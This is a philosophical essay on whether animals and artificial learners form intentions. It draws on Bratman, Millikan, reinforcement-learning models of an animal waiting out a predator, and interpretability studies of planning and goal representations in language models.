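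Wanting food without danger doesn't require a new basic desire either. An animal that values a meal at 10 and capture at −100 already prefers a safe meal to a risky one, though it may lack a way to get a safe one.

A desire that begins as a means to something else can later become independent of it through secondary reinforcement. For example, an animal that first wanted predators to leave so that it could eat could come to want them gone even when it isn't hungry. But this takes repeated experience, so it can't explain why the animal waits for them to leave the first time.

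The salt rats are the best evidence that a new want need not derive from an old one. They had never learned that salt would relieve their distress, yet they nibbled the lever and made the movements of rats tasting something pleasant. This suggests that the lever itself had become attractive, and that they didn't approach it only because they already wanted to feel better. Their desire was new to them, although it probably depended on a mechanism inherited from ancestors that did run short of salt. The waiting animal doesn't need a new desire of this kind, because it already wants to eat. It only has to realise that it could do so once the predator has gone.

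## When does a new plan count as an intention?

An animal could want the guarded food, realise that it could eat once the predator has gone, and still not wait. It might want to get away just as much, or keep changing its mind. If it hides in order to eat, it seems to need an intention to wait as well as a desire for the food and a belief about how to get it.

### Wanting, believing and intending

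Intentions, like desires and unlike beliefs, move an animal to change the world. Philosophers call this a directive function. But desires can conflict in a way that intentions normally can't. For example, an animal can want both to stay near food and to run away, though it can't sensibly intend to do both at once.

*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) repeats Cohen and Levesque's 1990 definition of intention as "choice with commitment". The philosopher Michael Bratman had explained this commitment in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). On his account, an intention settles what the agent will do, and the agent keeps to it unless there is a good reason to reconsider. An intention also prompts reasoning about means, because the agent still has to work out how to do what it intends.

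The *Primer* lists further roles that Bratman gives to intentions. An intention rules out other intentions that would conflict with it, and the agent keeps track of whether it is succeeding at what it intends. The agent doesn't have to intend every side effect it expects. According to *Agents and Philosophy*, Bratman also thinks that plans are partial, meaning they leave many steps to be worked out later.

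Suppose the animal intends to hide until the predator leaves. It hasn't yet decided where, so it looks for a refuge it can watch the predator from. It puts off going to the stream, and it keeps checking whether the predator is still there. It may expect to get cold, but it doesn't intend to, and it would be happy if the refuge were warm. It also doesn't have to intend that the predator leave, since hiding doesn't cause that.

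### Staying hidden while hunger rises

Commitment matters most when the animal's motives change during the wait. Suppose hiding carries no penalty, and a covered path leads away to a safe meal worth 4. Waiting is worth 6.4, so the animal hides. As it gets hungrier, food comes to feel twice as valuable, but only if the animal can eat it at once. The safe meal now feels worth 8, so an animal that decides again at every step will leave. If it always left after three steps, waiting would be worth only about 5.5 by its original values, compared with the full 6.4 if it kept to its decision.

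Hunger causes this problem only because it distorts the comparison between waiting and the safe meal. If it doubled the value of all food, waiting would be worth about 12.9 and the safe meal 8, so the animal would keep waiting however often it reconsidered.

The animal should still change its mind when it has a good reason, such as growing doubt that the predator will ever leave. The best policy for the doubtful animal described earlier is to hide for up to nine steps and then flee, and an intention to do that already allows for such doubt. If the intention to hide didn't depend on how long the predator had stayed, the animal could remain in its refuge until it starved.

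An experimenter could look for commitment by comparing two groups of animals that are equally hungry but became so at different times. The first group would start waiting when only slightly hungry and grow hungrier in the refuge. The second group would already be that hungry when they first saw the predator. If the second group took the safe meal while the first group stayed in hiding, the first group's earlier decision might have kept them there. Fear or habit might also have kept them there, so the experimenter should then remove the guarded food in full view. This would give an animal a good reason to leave only if it was waiting for that food.

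### Purposes that the animal doesn't represent

Bratman's account fits adult human planners, but an animal's purposes may be much simpler. In *Varieties of Purposive Behavior*, Millikan distinguishes a biological purpose, which is a function in the teleosemantic sense, from a purpose that the animal represents. Millikan imagines a mouse that runs away from a cat and, in the same movement, towards a broom and London. Its behaviour counts as running away from the cat, because that is what helped its ancestors survive. The mouse doesn't have to be thinking about survival, or even about getting away.

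The same is true of purposes that come from learning. If you smile whenever someone blinks, that person may start to blink more often. Blinking then has the purpose of making you smile, but the person doesn't blink with this in mind. Millikan concludes that learning to respond to a stimulus doesn't by itself produce thought.

The animal that hides out of fear and eats once its fear has faded may have only biological purposes. Its hiding has the purpose of keeping it safe, but the first time, it doesn't have the purpose of getting food, because hiding has never produced any. If hiding near food led to eating often enough, it would acquire that purpose, but the animal still might not represent it. So a biologist could correctly say that an experienced animal hides in order to eat without implying that it has a plan.

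Millikan calls an animal's purpose intentional only if the animal achieves it by using inner representations of its surroundings or its goals. Her model is again the honey bee's dance. An animal that contained the dance, the mechanism that produces it and the mechanism that responds to it would have a primitive kind of thought. But the dance represents where the nectar is and at the same time directs bees to go there. A similar state in the hiding animal might represent a predator and direct the animal to hide, without letting the animal use the information for anything else.

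Human beliefs and desires divide this work, and neither leads to action alone. People have to combine the two, which Millikan calls practical inference, to form an intention and then act. The planning animal needs at least a simple version of this. It must first know that predators leave, while that knowledge is still no use for getting food, and then combine it with its hunger.

Millikan adds that some animals may be unable to represent that something is *not* so. Such an animal could still come out of hiding when its predator-detecting state switched off. But to plan the wait, it has to consider the predator's absence while the predator is still there. In *Some different ways to think*, Millikan takes up Dennett's idea of creatures that try things out in their heads and asks what kinds of inner representation they might use, first in perception and then in thought freed from perception.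 Trying out the wait requires thought freed from perception, because the animal has to represent a scene it can't yet see.

An animal that did all this would have represented its goal and a way to reach it. That is enough for an intentional purpose by Millikan's standard, but not by Bratman's, because the animal might still work everything out again a moment later and do something else.

### Are means and ends chosen together?

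Learning theorists describe planning in much the same terms. *Information generation as a functional basis of consciousness* quotes the idea behind the Dyna design, that planning is "trying things in your head". In 2026, *Plans, Planning, and Intention* used this idea to challenge two claims it attributes to Bratman. The first is that forming an intention ends deliberation and comes before planning. The second is that forming an intention switches the agent from thinking about ends to thinking about means.

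The challenge assumes that planning consists of simulating future decisions and their outcomes in a learned model. If so, planning is how the agent deliberates, and an intention can't come before it. The agent also assigns a value to a goal only by simulating the steps that lead to it, so it selects the means and the end together.

The example of the waiting animal shows why this is plausible. The guarded food is worth 10 and the safe meal only 4, so an animal that chose its goal before considering the means would choose the guarded food. But the guarded food is worth pursuing only if the animal can wait for the predator to leave. Going straight to the food has a value of −45, and if the predator never left, the safe meal would be better. A sensible animal therefore needs to know whether waiting will work before it settles on a goal.

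*Plans, Planning, and Intention* supports its thesis with multi-stage tasks like the one Daw and colleagues used. These tasks provide little evidence about commitment, because a new trial begins every few moments, leaving little to stay committed to.

Bratman could also accept that some planning comes before an intention. The animal can compare waiting with fleeing before it knows which refuge it will use or how it will watch the predator. Once it has decided to wait, it can work out these details and stop thinking about the safe meal. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* anticipates this point and argues that simulation covers both coarse and fine choices, from getting a drink to the angle of the arm that reaches for it. A powerful enough planner could simulate all of them before acting. An animal with a predator in view probably can't, so it has to settle some questions before considering the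 rest.

### Why not decide again at every step?

Limited agents also have reason to commit themselves because they make mistakes. Suppose a hurried calculation wrongly sends the animal out of hiding one time in twenty. If it calculates once and keeps to the result, it has a 95 per cent chance of still being hidden when the predator leaves. Recalculating before every step lowers that chance to about 79 per cent, because a long wait gives the animal many opportunities to go wrong. Recalculating would still help if the original decision was mistaken, so the animal does best to reconsider when something relevant has changed. This is the strongest reply on Bratman's behalf, because it holds however the animal learned its model.

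*Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2026) defends intentions with a case of temptation. Someone has to do something unpleasant before Friday and can put it off each day, although the risk that something will get in the way keeps growing. People can decide to do such a thing early in the week and then do it. The paper considers three ways in which learning theory might explain this:

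- The person's action reveals what they preferred all along, so doing it early wasn't really costly.
- The person works out the growing risk and adopts a higher-level policy for controlling their choices.
- The person imagines acting early, builds a successor representation and joins the steps into a single chunk.

The paper argues that all of these fail because they treat every decision as a choice about what to do now. They use memory only for information about the world, but an agent with an intention must remember the decision itself and stay committed to it.

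The objection to the revealed-preference explanation is convincing, since that explanation would make it impossible to resist temptation. The appeal to a higher-level policy is harder to dismiss. A policy of reopening decisions only for good reasons would be a commitment of the kind Bratman describes, even if a learning theorist called it something else. An option, in the technical sense, has some of the same stability. An animal that follows "hide until the predator leaves" without choosing again has settled what to do, but the option alone won't make it look for a better refuge or reject conflicting plans.

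### Can an artificial learner have intentions?

One view is that even a model-free learner can have fast, unreflective intentions. This conflicts with the ordinary idea that intending something takes planning and some grasp of causes. But people do many things intentionally with hardly any thought, such as braking at a red light.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives a reason to take model-free learners seriously as agents, though not specifically as things with intentions. Butlin starts from Dretske's theory, which seems to imply that AlexNet, a network that labels photographs, is an agent. Training taught AlexNet to answer "panda" when its activity indicates a panda, much as reward taught the rat to press when its internal state indicated a light. Butlin thinks that AlexNet lacks instrumental behaviour, which means producing an output because it helps the system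 do well later. AlexNet's answers don't affect which photograph comes next, whereas a Q-learner's actions affect what it meets next. The Q-learner's update rule also passes credit for a reward back to the actions that made the reward possible.

If instrumental behaviour were enough for an intention, a Q-learner that had often hidden and then eaten would count as intending to wait. It couldn't have intended to wait the first time it hid, because the reward from food hadn't yet raised its value estimate for hiding.

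Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, sets a higher standard for acting for reasons and argues that learners can meet it if they use a model to search through possible futures. The waiting animal could meet this standard the first time it hid, if it hid because its search found that hiding led to food. But an animal that searched again at every step would also meet it, so an agent can act for a reason without the commitment that Bratman requires.

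Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, requires more of an intention. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Iwan Williams* episode, he compares states inside language models with human intentions on five features: directive function, how far ahead the state reaches, how abstract it is, commitment, and its role in planning. In one example, Anthropic researchers gave the company's model Claude a line of verse ending in "grab it" and found that the model represented "rabbit" before it began the next line. That representation influenced the next line's last word and the words leading up to it.

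Williams thinks the evidence for planning is fairly strong here, but has doubts about directive function. If a state's function depends on its history, the state has the function of directing output only if training favoured it for doing so. A model learning to predict existing text isn't producing any of its own, so a state that later directs its writing may have developed for another purpose. Training by reward normally requires the model to produce text, so it could give the state this function.

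Williams finds that the models differ most from people in how they commit to a plan. Claude represented "habit" as a possible ending at the same time as "rabbit", and both influenced what it wrote. If Claude wrote the line again, the line might end differently. This shows that the model hadn't fully settled on a word before it started, but it might still settle on one partway through. A hiding animal may also still feel drawn to the safe meal, and whether it is committed depends on how easily that attraction can change what it does.

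In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) tested a language model for features of intention drawn partly from Bratman. They gave it lists of two to four programming tasks, such as checking for palindromes, and looked for activity that represented the next task. They found it in the output of 122 attention heads, components that bring information from earlier text to the word or symbol the model is processing. Three symbols before the model began a task, this activity was enough to produce a correct description of it more than 90 per cent of the time. When they transferred the activity to a program in another language, the model usually carried out the same task there, with different code.

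The activity also lasted while the model worked, often for more than 30 symbols. Passing the goal from one symbol to the next can't fully explain this, because each step uses at least one of the model's 64 layers. The goal became readable only after layer 40, so the model could have passed it along for at most 24 symbols. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading the task list and comparing it with the code written so far. When they changed what a larger set of 250 heads read from the list, the model switched to the substituted task about 94 per cent of the time.

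Whether this counts as an intention depends partly on whether the agent has to keep the same state over time. Sen Sharma and colleagues note that some theories of human memory also say people retrieve goals when they need them. The model can reread an instruction without deciding again whether to follow it, so its method is compatible with commitment. But the user wrote the task list, while the waiting animal would have to make its own decision and remember it. The researchers also report that models of this size don't reliably keep to their goals when they meet unexpected obstacles.

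Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that looking inside language models for beliefs, desires or intentions is too fragile a method unless researchers ground it in behaviour. Researchers could gather both internal and behavioural evidence from a network trained to wait out predators. Halfway through a wait, they could strengthen its representation of the safe meal just enough that it would have left for that meal if it hadn't yet started waiting. A network committed to its plan should stay hidden despite this change, but leave at once if the guarded food disappears.
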